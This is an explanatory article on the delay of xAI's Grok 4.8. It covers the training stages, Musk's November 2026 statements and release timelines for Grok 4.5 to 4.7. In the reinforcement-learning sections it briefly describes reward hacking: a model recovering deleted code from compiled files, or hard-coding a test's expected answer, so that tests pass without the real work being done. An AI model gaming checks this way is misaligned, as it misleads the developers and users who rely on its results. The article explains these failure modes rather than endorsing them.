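# Musk's explanation of the Grok 4.8 delay: cleaned fine-tuning data and a "positive feedback loop"

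## What is Grok 4.8, and how is such a model trained?

Grok 4.8 is an unreleased large language model that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was still training in the autumn of 2026. A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time by computing which piece is likely to come next. Earlier Grok models answer questions, write code and operate other software this way. Schock (2026), in *Grok 4.8*, an article on a German smart-home site, found no official release date, price or test score for the model as of 6 December. Nearly everything public about it comes from Musk's posts on X. In November he explained why it was taking longer than its predecessors, and much of his explanation concerned particular stages of training.

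xAI began as a separate company. It bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Grok (xAI)*. The company now trades as SpaceXAI, although some of its newer web pages, among them SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026), use the name SpaceXSI. Grok is its family of models. Three came out in quick succession in 2026. xAI built Grok 4.5 with the coding-software company Cursor and released it on 8 July, as reported in 每经网's *SpaceX联手Cursor发布Grok 4.5* (2026). Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August, with SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), and Grok 4.7 on 21 September, with SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026).

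The company also runs Grok Bot, a service of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks. It opened as a beta on 11 August with SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), and version 1.0 followed on 2 November with SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026). Each user's Bots share a computer in the cloud and sign in to that user's apps. SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot is now included with more plans* (2026) lists jobs such as sorting an inbox and handling routine refunds. Musk chose Grok Bot as the first place to offer Grok 4.8. He reportedly said in early October that most requests to the Bots are simple and that an especially fast variant of 4.8 would answer them.

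Musk wrote on 14 September that Grok 4.8 has 2.5 trillion parameters and that xAI was training it on a new C++ software stack, according to *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Grok 4.5 has 1.5 trillion, so Grok 4.8 would be about two-thirds larger. The parameter count is a rough measure of a model's size and a less reliable measure of its ability. In a "mixture-of-experts" model such as Grok 4.5, for example, each piece of text passes through only part of the network. The software stack is the set of programs that divide the calculations among thousands of processors and keep the processors synchronized. C++ is a programming language that gives engineers close control over the hardware. xAI has published no technical description of Grok 4.8, so both details rest on Musk's word.

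### Pretraining

Training a model means adjusting its parameters. A model like Grok 4.8 goes through three main stages of training, and each later stage starts with the parameters from the stage before it.

A small coding job can illustrate all three. The job is to write a function called `median` that takes a list of numbers and returns the middle one by size, or the average of the two middle numbers if the list has an even length. Two tests check that `median([3, 1, 2])` returns 2 and `median([4, 1, 3, 2])` returns 2.5. Code that doesn't sort the list fails the first test because it returns 1, the number in the middle position.

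In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns from a very large collection of text, cut into tokens (words or fragments of words). *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that Grok 4, the 2025 model from which the current series descends, learned to predict the next token in "math, coding, and other data". Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes training material for Grok 4.5 that included trillions of tokens recording how programmers and AI agents work on code.

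At every token the model assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and the training software computes a penalty from the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that really came next:

penalty = −ln *p*

Say the collection contains a correct `median` function with the line `return ordered[mid]`, and the model gives `mid` a probability of 0.1 at that point. The penalty is about 2.3. The software then shifts the parameters very slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty. If later passes over similar code raise the probability to 0.5, the penalty falls to about 0.7. Pretraining repeats this step over trillions of tokens.

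Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given the sentence "Write a function that returns the median of a list", it may well write the function. It may also write "Then write one that returns the mode", because sentences like the first often appear on exercise sheets, where another exercise follows. Its parameters contain the information needed to write a correct `median`, along with traces of incorrect versions that people have posted online.

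In practice, the stage has no clear boundaries. Before the later stages of Grok 4.6's training, xAI gave the model what the company calls a supplemental training run, which was longer than the one for Grok 4.5. The added material included high-quality engineering data and model-written text on reasoning and technical subjects.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, trains the base model to respond to requests. It uses a much smaller set of data, made up of requests that are each paired with a good answer. In the earlier example, the request for `median` would be paired with a solution that sorts the list and treats even lengths separately. When the model is meant to work as an agent, the answer is a trace, a record of each step from opening the files to running the tests. xAI had Grok 4.5 write new traces for Grok 4.6's SFT stage, and other models checked them so that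 problematic ones could be removed.

The arithmetic is the same as in pretraining. The software computes −ln *p* for each token, usually just those in the answer, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the total. Given a request, the model then produces the kind of answer its examples contained. SpaceXAI calls the resulting model an SFT checkpoint. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters.

SFT's weakness is that it trains the model to imitate examples without running the code to check that it works. A correct solution in an unusual style gets a high penalty, while one that matches the example except for a wrong index gets a low penalty even though it fails the tests. The model also picks up whatever the examples contain. If a tenth of them omit a necessary sorting step, the model will probably omit it sometimes too.

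### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model gets a task without an example answer. It makes an attempt, and a grader gives the attempt a score, called the reward. For `median`, the grader can be a few lines of code that run the two tests and return 1 if both pass and 0 otherwise.

xAI has not published its exact method, but a common one works like this. The model makes, say, eight attempts at the same task. Suppose two pass. The average reward is 0.25, so the passing attempts are 0.75 above average and the failing ones 0.25 below. The software adjusts the parameters to make every token of the passing attempts a little more likely, and every token of the failing ones a little less likely, in proportion to those differences. Then it moves on to the next task. What comes out is a model that more often does the things that earned reward, including things that no example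 ever showed it.

Someone has to supply the training tasks, each with a reliable way to check the result. For Grok 4.5, according to Cursor, engineers specified a problem and how to verify a solution, and large groups of AI agents then built and tested the environment around it. NeuronFeed, a news digest, reports that there were hundreds of thousands of tasks and that some attempts ran for hours. For its own earlier model, Composer 2.5, Cursor took real code, deleted a function that had tests, and rewarded the model for restoring it, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Launches Composer 2.5 After Musk Invites Public To Test*. Our `median` could be such a function.

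The same setup shows how RL can go wrong. Cursor warned that a model could recover the deleted code from leftover compiled files instead of working out the solution. The tests would still pass, and the reward would be 1. Getting a high score without doing the task as intended is called reward hacking, and the arithmetic above reinforces it as strongly as a real solution.

### Why the stages run in this order

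The main reason is how much each stage can learn from a given amount of computing. Pretraining gets a correction at every token, hundreds of them from a single page. RL gets one number at the end of an attempt, and that number is useful only if attempts differ. If all eight versions of `median` fail, every attempt is exactly average and the parameters stay where they are. A model that passes one time in a thousand will produce at least one success in fewer than 1% of its groups of eight. A model that passes one time in four will do so in about 90% of them. So pretraining and SFT have to bring the model to the point where it sometimes succeeds, and RL can take over from there. (The problem returns at the other end. Once all eight attempts pass, there is again nothing to learn, which fits Cursor's remark that it had to design problems that even the best models fail.)

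Reversing the stages would also undo earlier training, because extended practice at predicting web text after RL would pull the model back towards continuing exercise sheets. The order is still an engineering choice, and developers sometimes change it. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a base model, with no SFT. It learned to reason well, but its writing was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek restored a small SFT stage for the version it meant people to use.

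Because each stage builds on the parameters from the one before, the work needed to fix a fault depends on the stage where it entered. Several weeks into RL, an engineer might notice the model writing `if numbers == [3, 1, 2]: return 2`, which hard-codes the answer to a test. The engineer traces the habit to a batch of SFT examples that did the same thing. More RL on the same tests won't remove it, since the hard-coded answer passes and earns full reward. The team can write better tests and hope that RL trains the habit away, or it can fix the examples, go back to the base model, and run SFT again. The second option also means repeating the RL, because the earlier RL adjusted a model that the team has now discarded.

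xAI's recent releases include two faults of different depths. Musk had promised Grok 4.7 for 12 September and then said it needed a few more days. The likely cause, as IT之家 reported it, was a part of the RL reward that penalised long responses too heavily, so that the model abandoned hard tasks early and checked its own work poorly. That fault sat in the last stage, and the model came out nine days after the promised date. The other fault lay in Grok 4.5's training data, which by accident included an old copy of Cursor's own code. This gave the model an unfair advantage on CursorBench, Cursor's test of coding ability. Cursor didn't go back. It released the model, left that test out of its published results, and removed the data for future models.

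### Four different kinds of "done"

Musk's dates for a model can refer to the end of base-model training, the start of a private beta or the release. Grok 4.5 passed all three milestones in public. In May 2026 he said that a base model called V9-Medium, with 1.5 trillion parameters, had finished training and that fine-tuning and RL were under way, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026). At that point xAI had a program that continued text, but not a product. A private beta opened at SpaceX and Tesla at the end of June, while RL was still improving the model, as reported in Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*. In such a beta, selected people can use a version of the model that may change from week to week. The release came on 8 July, when paying customers could use a named version at a published price. This was more than a month after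 the base model had finished training, even though Grok 4.5 moved quickly.

Base models and products are also easy to confuse. In July Musk said that a model with 2 trillion parameters would finish its initial training within a week. That model probably became Grok 4.7, though xAI has not published Grok 4.7's size. IT之家 took it to be Grok 4.6, but xAI described Grok 4.6 as building on Grok 4.5, while Grok 4.7 got "a new, larger base model".

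The ambiguity matters more with Grok 4.8. In September, Musk forecast that the model would finish training that week and start RL. RL is itself training, so he must have meant that pretraining was about to finish. Eight weeks later, on 10 November, he said that the model had entered RL after pretraining, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). The two statements seem to describe the same step. Perhaps RL started much later than he had forecast, or perhaps it started, stopped and started again. It is unclear from his reported statements which happened. SFT normally comes between pretraining and RL, but the September forecast, as reported, didn't mention it.

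He next gave a date for a limited beta, with access for some Grok Bot users later that week. Schock, citing the site TestingCatalog, said one or two weeks of polishing would follow. On 29 November, *xAI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the consultancy Big Hat Group, still listed Grok 4.8 as reportedly in beta testing, with no public model ID (the name developers use to call a model from their software). A week later, the only hint of a release date was a teaser image on X with a pale "9" in one corner, which the person who posted it took to mean 9 December.

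## What did Musk say in November 2026, and how was it received?

Musk made his remarks about Grok 4.8 on X on Tuesday, 10 November 2026. The fullest account in English is a short news item that EconoTimes published the next day, and it doesn't quote him. The Chinese technology site 快科技 published *2.5万亿参数 马斯克再谈Grok 4.8大模型* (2026) at 13:36 GMT on the 10th, so he had posted at least some of the remarks by then. IBTimes UK published a separate story about his comparison of Grok 4.8 with a competitor's model, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). In December, Schock added some details from the site TestingCatalog. Most of the announcement therefore survives only as journalists' paraphrase, some of it in German or Chinese.

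| What Musk said | Form in which it survives | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.8 has entered RL after pretraining | Paraphrase | EconoTimes |
| C and C++ systems have replaced JAX and SGLang | Paraphrase | EconoTimes; 快科技 mentions only C |
| xAI has extensively revised the SFT dataset | Paraphrase | EconoTimes |
| Evaluation scores are rising | Paraphrase | EconoTimes, Schock |
| The model is a major departure from Grok 4.7, but its current state doesn't impress him | Paraphrase | EconoTimes |
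| Some Grok Bot users will get access that week | Paraphrase | EconoTimes; Schock has "mid-November" |
| xAI does not optimise for benchmarks | Paraphrase | Schock, 快科技 |
| Grok 4.8 is "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5 | Musk's words | IBTimes UK, Schock |
| Grok 5 will pass Opus 5.5 in two or three months | Paraphrase | IBTimes UK |

The table omits Musk's remark that training was in a "positive feedback loop" because its exact wording, date and source post are unconfirmed. He may have written it in the same thread on 10 November, or in a reply to somebody on another day. Neither EconoTimes nor Schock mentions a loop, and the closest thing in either account is the rising evaluation scores. Press coverage in general also seems to have left the phrase out.

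If Musk meant only that scores were rising, he used "positive feedback loop" loosely. That would be a much weaker claim, because scores on tasks like the training tasks rise in almost any working RL run. In a feedback loop, each improvement helps produce the next. Musk may have meant this, but the reported statements don't describe it.

### The rewrite, the data and the delay

JAX is Google's library for writing the calculations that train a neural network. SGLang is an open-source program for inference, or running a model to produce text. RL needs both kinds of software, because the model has to write its attempts before anything can score them. According to EconoTimes, the C and C++ replacements handle RL and inference.

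It isn't clear how close the new programs were to being finished. EconoTimes reported Musk as saying that xAI "replaced" the old ones, but according to the headline in 快科技, the company was still rebuilding its lower layers in C. If the second version is right, the new software could have delayed the model again after 10 November. But the difference may only reflect the headline writer's choice of tense.

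According to BestHub's *SpaceX Switches Large‑Model Training Stack from JAX to C, Claiming Ten‑fold Speedup*, Musk had already announced by May 2026 that a training stack written in C had replaced JAX, and that the inference software would follow. The rewrite had therefore been under way for about six months when he gave it as a reason for the delay, and xAI had released three models in that time.

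In EconoTimes's account, the only cause Musk gives outright is the rewrite, which he called "one reason" that development took longer. That wording allows for other causes, and the data revision is an obvious candidate. EconoTimes mentions it in the next sentence, but only as something xAI did, without connecting it to the schedule. The line under the headline likewise presents the rewrite as a reason and the data as something the team "also revised".

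Perhaps Musk named both causes in one post and the journalist compressed it. Or he may have blamed the software and then mentioned the data as an upcoming improvement. It's impossible to tell which without the original post. Musk reportedly blamed the rewrite, and the data revision is a plausible second cause that he may have named. Schock doesn't mention the fine-tuning data.

### The comparison with Claude Opus 5.5

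Asked on X how Grok 4.8 compared with Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, one of xAI's main competitors, Musk replied "Not as good". This reply is the best-documented part of the day because two outlets quote it in the same words. He also called Opus 5.5 "a masterpiece".

Musk's three words have no verb, so it is unclear whether they describe the present or the future. Grok 4.8 was in the middle of RL, and he may have been comparing that week's version with a finished product. IBTimes UK read the reply as a forecast and wrote that the model "will trail" Opus 5.5. That reading seems more likely, because Musk immediately named Grok 5 as the model that would overtake Opus 5.5. If he had expected Grok 4.8 to close the gap during the rest of its RL run, he could have said so.

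The admission deserves more weight than most of what he said that day, since a company's owner gains little by ranking his next product below a competitor's. But BestHub reported that SpaceX had rented computing capacity to Anthropic on a 180-day lease, so Musk was praising a company that had been his customer. That may have made him more willing to praise Anthropic, though it hardly explains why he would rank his own model lower.

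Musk had been saying similar things since September. On the 14th, a week before Grok 4.7 came out, he said that model was roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 5.0 but not with 5.1, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). He said Grok 4.8 would be a clear improvement, Grok 4.9 might reach the class of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Fable, and Grok 5 might surpass everything then available. When someone asked how close Grok 4.8 would be to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match people at all kinds of mental work), he replied that Grok 5 would be AGI.

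Two weeks later, he told the broadcaster China Media Group in an interview that Grok was behind Anthropic's strongest model. PCWPlus' *Elon Musk elismerte, hogy a Grok évekkel le van maradva az Anthropictól*, a Hungarian news story, turned this into a headline about a gap of years, along with a claim that Grok was improving by 100% a month. According to the line beneath the headline, Grok Bot's user base was doubling each month, so the figure is not evidence of fast technical progress in the model.

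"Not as good" was only a small retreat from the September remarks. Musk had promised that Grok 4.8 would beat a model he ranked with Opus 5.0, and Grok 4.8 could do that comfortably and still fall short of Opus 5.5.

Musk's forecast for Grok 5 is easier to check. Two to three months from 10 November is about 10 January to 10 February 2027, so the deadline had not passed by early December. The schedule was tight, because Grok 4.8 was still unreleased then and the September plan put Grok 4.9 before Grok 5. However, Grok 5 was already in training on the new C software by May, according to BestHub.

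Grok 5 could also pass Opus 5.5 in February and still trail whatever Anthropic was offering by then. Beating one named model is a narrower ambition than Musk's in September, when he talked about surpassing everything on the market.

### What Musk left out

In his reported statements, Musk did not say what was wrong with the fine-tuning data. It might have included wrong answers, answers in a poor style, near-duplicates, or text that xAI no longer wanted to use for legal reasons. Each problem would need a different fix and would affect the finished model differently.

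He gave no quantities either. "Extensive revisions" could mean that xAI threw out a large part of the dataset, or that it kept nearly every request and rewrote the answers. Calling the work a clean-up suggests removal, but the wording in EconoTimes would also fit a dataset that had grown. A count of examples before and after, or the share of answers that changed, would have settled this. Musk gave less detail than xAI had published about the SFT data for Grok 4.6.

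The reported statements also give no indication of when xAI revised the data, which is probably the most serious gap in explaining the delay. If xAI finished the new dataset while pretraining was still running, the work might not have delayed the release at all, because the two jobs can be done in parallel. But if xAI discovered a problem after SFT or midway through RL, it would have had to repeat a stage.

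Schock points out that Musk gave no values for the evaluation scores. Musk didn't name the tests or say how fast the scores were rising. Published benchmarks would have been the easy way to provide these details, but he had also said that xAI does not optimise for them. According to the headline in 快科技, he promised never to cheat to climb the rankings.

Such a policy makes sense because a developer can raise a benchmark score by training on questions that resemble the test, and the model may be no better at anything else. Grok 4.5's accidental advantage on CursorBench was a recent reminder of this risk. But a developer can still run a benchmark it hasn't trained for and publish the result, so Musk's promise explains why Grok 4.8 might score lower than people expect, but not why there were no scores.

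He also did not say, in any reported statement, what feeds the loop. The phrase makes sense only if some output of training goes back in as an input, and it could refer to several different things, such as a model writing its own training examples or engineers working faster because they use Grok.

### Reactions

Few people commented on the substance of Musk's explanation, and no AI researcher or financial analyst appears to have publicly assessed the data claim or the loop claim under their own name. Specialists had little to assess, because AI companies revise their fine-tuning data all the time and Musk gave no figure for this revision that anyone could dispute. Most readers of the news coverage never saw the loop claim.

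Journalists mostly covered other parts of the announcement. EconoTimes led with the start of RL and the limited rollout, and reported the rest without comment. IBTimes UK was the friendliest, running its story under a line that began "Even fierce AI rivals can recognise excellence". That line compliments Musk's manners but isn't evidence for or against his account of the delay.

The sharpest criticism came from 快科技, which wrote that Musk's space business is strong and xAI earns good money selling computing power, but xAI's own language models are not doing so well. It described Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 as 高开低走, a stock-market expression for a share that opens high and then slides. A recovery would depend on Grok 4.8, which the site thought should normally have come out at the end of October. 快科技 was criticising xAI's record and did not challenge Musk's explanation. That record is still a fair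 reason for caution, because if three launches in a row have faded, a promise about the fourth needs better support than rising scores that nobody outside the company can see.

Schock was sceptical for a different reason. He noted that Musk had already missed one date for this model, and that the coverage rests essentially on a single source and Musk's own posts. The same caution applies to Schock's article, which he produced with AI tools, according to his site. The claim that evaluation scores are rising rests on Musk's remark alone, however many pages repeat it.

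Kevin Kaminski of Big Hat Group, who writes for companies that buy AI services, said on 29 November that reported testing is "evidence of development activity, not production availability". He advised customers to prepare test questions and acceptance criteria for Grok 4.8 but not to plan purchases around it. He did not discuss the reasons for the delay.

The Grok 5 forecast also drew some impatience. In December, ITBear's *Grok 5迟迟未至，马斯克的10万亿参数豪赌何时兑现* (2026) asked when Musk's bet on a model with 10 trillion parameters would pay off. Another ITBear headline that month gave Grok 5 a size of 6 trillion, so outsiders were evidently unsure even how large the model that was supposed to beat Opus 5.5 would be.

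### The beta

On 10 November, Musk said that some Grok Bot users would get access by about 15 November and that the polishing would end between 22 and 29 November.

The first step probably happened. Big Hat Group says two news sites, AI Shift News and The Grid Finance, reported that xAI was testing several variants of Grok 4.8 through Grok Bot. This account is second-hand and doesn't include a start date or the number of users. But it fits Musk's October plan for an especially fast variant, which would mean at least two versions in circulation.

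Having several variants would make the beta harder to learn from, because someone who tried Grok 4.8 in a Bot might not have been able to tell whether it was the small, quick version or the full model. Schock found it unclear which variant xAI intended to release widely. Neither he nor Kaminski cites results from people who took part.

Grok 4.8 had not been released by 6 December, a week after the end of the range Musk had given. The newest text model in xAI's release notes for developers was still Grok 4.7, so Grok 4.8 had no model ID, price or stated context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Independent testers had published no benchmark results for it.

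## How late is Grok 4.8 compared with Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7?

Grok 4.8 still wasn't out on 6 December, 76 days after Grok 4.7, which made it five to six weeks late by xAI's summer pace. Grok 4.6 had followed Grok 4.5 after 35 days, and Grok 4.7 had followed Grok 4.6 after 40. At that pace, Grok 4.8 would have come out between 26 and 31 October, since Grok 4.7 was released on 21 September. This matches 快科技's view that the model should have appeared at the end of October. Musk gave his explanation on 10 November, 50 days after Grok 4.7's release.

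In the table below, the promised date is the last one Musk gave before the release. Prices are in dollars per million tokens, first for text the model reads and then for text it writes.

| Model | Promised | Released | Base model | Main additions to the training data | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 9 July | 8 July | 1.5 trillion parameters | Trillions of tokens from Cursor | $2 / $6 |
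| Grok 4.6 | Week of 10 August | 12 August | Probably the same one | Model-written reasoning text, engineering data, new SFT traces | $2 / $6 |
| Grok 4.7 | About 12 September | 21 September | New, 2.1 trillion | Harder and longer RL tasks | $2 / $6 |
| Grok 4.8 | Limited beta by about 15 November | Not by 6 December | New, 2.5 trillion | Revised SFT dataset | Not announced |

Grok 4.5 and 4.6 came out no later than the last dates Musk gave for them. On the morning of 8 July, PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) reported that he had promised Grok 4.5 for the next day, and xAI launched it within hours, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On SpaceX's first earnings call, on 4 August, he promised Grok 4.6 for the following week and Grok 4.7 within weeks of that, according to *马斯克：Grok 4.6下周发布，SpaceX全量数据将用于模型训练* on the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体. Grok 4.6 came out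 on the Wednesday of the promised week. The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals* takes the date and parameter count for Grok 4.7 from Musk's posts on X.

The price column lists the same prices for these models, but customers pay by the token, so a model that uses more tokens on a task costs more. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent company that tests AI models, measured an average cost of $0.31 per task for Grok 4.5 in July. *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports $0.84 for Grok 4.6. xAI had also raised one of the smaller charges, for input the system has recently processed and stored, from $0.30 to $0.50 per million tokens.

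### Three releases from two base models

The three models didn't take equal amounts of work, so counting the days between their releases can be misleading. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) explains that AI companies often reuse a base model across releases. xAI seems to have done this with Grok 4.6. Its release post mentions a longer supplemental training run but no new base, and SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) likewise lists longer training among the main improvements, but not a new base. xAI hasn't published Grok 4.6's size, so the 1.5 trillion parameters given in most accounts is an inference from the apparent reuse of the base model, though a fairly safe one.

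Grok 4.8 gets a new base, as Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7 did, so it makes sense to compare the wait for it with the 75 days between those two models. Seventy-five days after Grok 4.7 was 5 December. By this count, Grok 4.8 wasn't late when Musk explained the delay, and it was one day late on 6 December.

One earlier interval is weak evidence of what is normal, and Musk himself accepted on 10 November that development had taken longer. But Grok 4.8 seems late partly because xAI released no model in between. In August, while its larger base was still unfinished, xAI released an improved version of the old one. It could have done the same with Grok 4.7 in October. Perhaps the engineers who would have improved Grok 4.7 were busy with Grok 4.8 and the new software, but xAI hasn't said.

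The version numbers make this history harder to follow, because one of them moved. On the day Grok 4.5 came out, Musk said that a version with 2 trillion parameters would arrive at the end of July, according to 量子位's *马斯克Grok重回牌桌！新模型性能追平Opus更快还更省，Token直接砍到1/4* (2026), a launch report from a Chinese AI news site. This was the run that IT之家 took to be Grok 4.6 and that probably became Grok 4.7. (Musk's later figure of 2.1 trillion is presumably the same run, counted less roughly.)

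Going by version numbers, the two delays were short. "Grok 4.6", expected at the end of July, came 12 days late, and Grok 4.7 came nine days after its promised date. But the larger model was delayed by 52 days, from 31 July to 21 September. That delay is the closest precedent for Grok 4.8, and it happened two months before Musk explained a delay.

### The penalty that held up Grok 4.7

At the start of September, Musk promised Grok 4.7 in ten days. It missed that date by nine days, a delay that IT之家 tentatively attributes to the RL penalty on long responses.

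Developers use such a penalty because every token costs computing time, and a model in RL will often drift towards very long attempts if extra reasoning slightly improves its chances. xAI hasn't published its formula. A simple version would be:

reward = (1 if the tests pass, otherwise 0) − *c* × (thousands of tokens written)

Whether RL teaches the model to keep trying or to give up depends on the size of *c*. Suppose the model solves a hard task one time in five if it works through 40,000 tokens. With *c* at 0.01, the average reward for trying is 0.2 − 0.4, or −0.2, while giving up after 1,000 tokens gets −0.01, so RL makes giving up more likely. With *c* at 0.002, trying gets 0.12 on average and giving up gets −0.002, so RL makes the model more likely to keep trying.

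The penalty affects checking similarly. Suppose a finished solution has a 90% chance of passing, and spending another 5,000 tokens on checking would raise that to 93%. The check adds 0.03 to the expected reward, which is less than the heavy penalty of 0.05 for those tokens but more than the light penalty of 0.01. So a single badly chosen number can produce both reported symptoms, making a model abandon hard tasks too early and fail to check its work properly. The same model would look fine on easy tasks, even pleasantly quick, which may be why xAI noticed the problem so late.

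The heavy penalty was plausibly meant to make Grok 4.7 use fewer tokens. The Standard reported that Musk had said beforehand that the model would use tokens more efficiently than Grok 4.6, and penalizing length is the obvious way to achieve that. But this aim conflicted with xAI's decision to weight the RL tasks towards problems that take many hours, where a per-token penalty does the most harm.

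xAI evidently corrected the balance before the release. Its SpaceXAI announcement opens by praising Grok 4.7 because it "works longer on difficult tasks" and checks its own work more carefully, which are exactly the habits that had gone wrong. On 14 September Musk had mentioned another repair still to do, to the model's multimodal performance (its handling of images and other material besides text), according to IT之家. The announcement doesn't mention that one.

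### When did Grok 4.8 start reinforcement learning?

On 14 September Musk expected Grok 4.8 to start RL within days, and on 10 November he said that it had entered RL. If both statements are accurate and describe the same event, RL began by about 20 September, weeks before the November statement. If the model entered RL only shortly before 10 November, the September forecast was wrong by around seven weeks, more than the whole delay.

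The mildest explanation is loose wording. EconoTimes wrote that the model "had entered" RL, which would be true on 10 November even if RL had begun in September. The mention of a new development phase in the same sentence is the reporter's interpretation. A seven-week RL run also wouldn't have been unusual for xAI. When the base model for Grok 4.5 was finished in May, Musk wrote in a post listed on Backlist that fine-tuning was under way and RL would begin in a few days. Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July, so its RL lasted five to nine weeks. On 10 November Musk was also promising a beta within days, which would be fast for a model that had only just finished SFT.

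However, this reading doesn't explain the delay. If pretraining ended and RL began on time, then Grok 4.8 was on pace with Grok 4.5, and Musk had no reason to say that development took longer. This reading also seems inconsistent with his remark that the model's current state didn't impress him, though a demanding owner might say that at any stage.

Pretraining may have overrun. The model was larger than any earlier Grok, xAI was training it on new software, and Musk's forecast for the 2-trillion-parameter model had already been far too optimistic. But he made the September forecast only days ahead, and the end of a pretraining run is fairly easy to predict because the number of tokens left to process is known, so an overrun of seven weeks would mean that something had broken.

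Alternatively, pretraining may have finished in September, but the model then had to wait for a fine-tuning dataset, which xAI was revising extensively, and for working RL programs, which xAI was replacing. If xAI ran SFT once, disliked the result and ran it again on better data, that alone would have delayed RL. Musk left SFT out of his September forecast, so he may not have allowed for any of this.

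Nobody has reported that xAI began RL in September, discarded the result and started again. A serious fault in the SFT data could force such a restart, but the RL fault in Grok 4.7 became public within days, so a much bigger fault might well have become public too.

A late start to RL, while the model waited for data, software or both, fits the record best. Only this explanation uses the causes in Musk's account. The programs he blamed were for RL and inference, which a model needs after pretraining, and the dataset he mentioned is for the stage between pretraining and RL. Loose wording remains a possible explanation, because the whole argument depends on a reporter's choice of tense. The evidence that pretraining overran or that RL was restarted is weaker.

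### Did the improvements get bigger?

A later release may be worth the wait if it brings a larger improvement. The best-known independent measure is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several test results into one score. In August, Artificial Analysis gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61, compared with 56 for Grok 4.5 and 38 for Grok 4.3. Grok 4.5 therefore gained 18 points over Grok 4.3, and Grok 4.6 gained five more.

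The gains shrank, but the starting point was unusually low. Musk said that the base model behind Grok 4.3 had many fundamental flaws, according to 钛媒体's *马斯克：Grok 4.5接近Opus，每月发一个新模型，AI圈要变天？*, and Grok 4.5 had three times as many parameters as Grok 4.3. Grok 4.6 used the same base as Grok 4.5, so its gain of five points in 35 days is respectable.

Grok 4.7 can't be added to this series because the index changed. On 4 September, 17 days before the model came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced some of the tests and changed their weights, partly to make the results harder to game. Further changes followed in October. On a later version of the index, the company's page *Grok 4.6* lists that model at 31 instead of 61, and at $4.68 per task instead of $0.84. The score fell because the tests had become harder, so comparing a new score for Grok 4.7 with the old 61 would wrongly suggest that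 the newer model was much worse.

xAI's own release posts offer a partial substitute, because each compares the new model with the one before. The table gives the gains for tests that appear in both posts. Elo is a rating system borrowed from chess, in which a difference in points corresponds to an expected share of wins.

| Test | Gain of Grok 4.6 over 4.5 | Gain of Grok 4.7 over 4.6 | Same version of the test? |
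| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 11.9 percentage points | 5.8 | Yes |
| Harvey (legal work) | 2.9 percentage points | 3.8 | Apparently |
| CursorBench (coding) | 3.2 percentage points | 5.9 | No |
| Terminal-Bench (work in a command line) | 10.3 percentage points | 17.7 | No |
| AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | 264 Elo points | 111 | No |
| GDPval (professional tasks) | 227 Elo points | 90 | No |

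Three gains grew and three shrank. In most rows, xAI ran Grok 4.7 at its "xhigh" effort setting and Grok 4.6 at "high", so part of the second gain may come from letting the newer model work for longer. DeepSWE is the exception, since SpaceXAI marks Grok 4.7's score there as a high-effort one. It is also the clearest case of an unchanged test, so it is the fairest comparison in the table, and its second gain was about half the first.

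The improvement also shrank as a share of the tasks left to solve, so having less room to improve near 100% doesn't explain the fall. Grok 4.6 solved about 26% of the DeepSWE tasks that Grok 4.5 had failed, after subtracting any it newly got wrong. By the same measure, Grok 4.7 solved about 17% of the tasks that Grok 4.6 had failed.

The Elo leads shrank even with the extra effort. Under the usual formula, a lead of 264 points means winning about 82% of comparisons, and a lead of 111 means about 65%. Artificial Analysis re-anchored these scales in September. Shifting a whole scale changes every rating but not the gaps between them, so the gaps are safer to compare than the ratings. However, the company also changed its sampling, which may have affected the gaps.

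Grok 4.7, with a new, larger base and a longer RL run, improved about as much as Grok 4.6 had with cheaper work on the old base, and perhaps less. The results don't show gains growing from one release to the next. They also come from xAI, which chose the tests.

### Musk's promises and what came of them

At the end of June, Musk promised a new model trained from scratch every month for the rest of the year. 钛媒体 doubted it, noting xAI's history of delays and asking whether the plan reflected faster research or only a marketing schedule. xAI released a model each month through September, but no new flagship in October or November. Grok 4.6 was not trained from scratch, so xAI delivered only two models in five months that met Musk's promise.

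Musk also missed some smaller deadlines. On 8 July he said a version of Grok 4.5 with a million-token context window would follow in a week. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis still listed Grok 4.5 at 500,000 tokens, and Grok 4.6 had the same limit.

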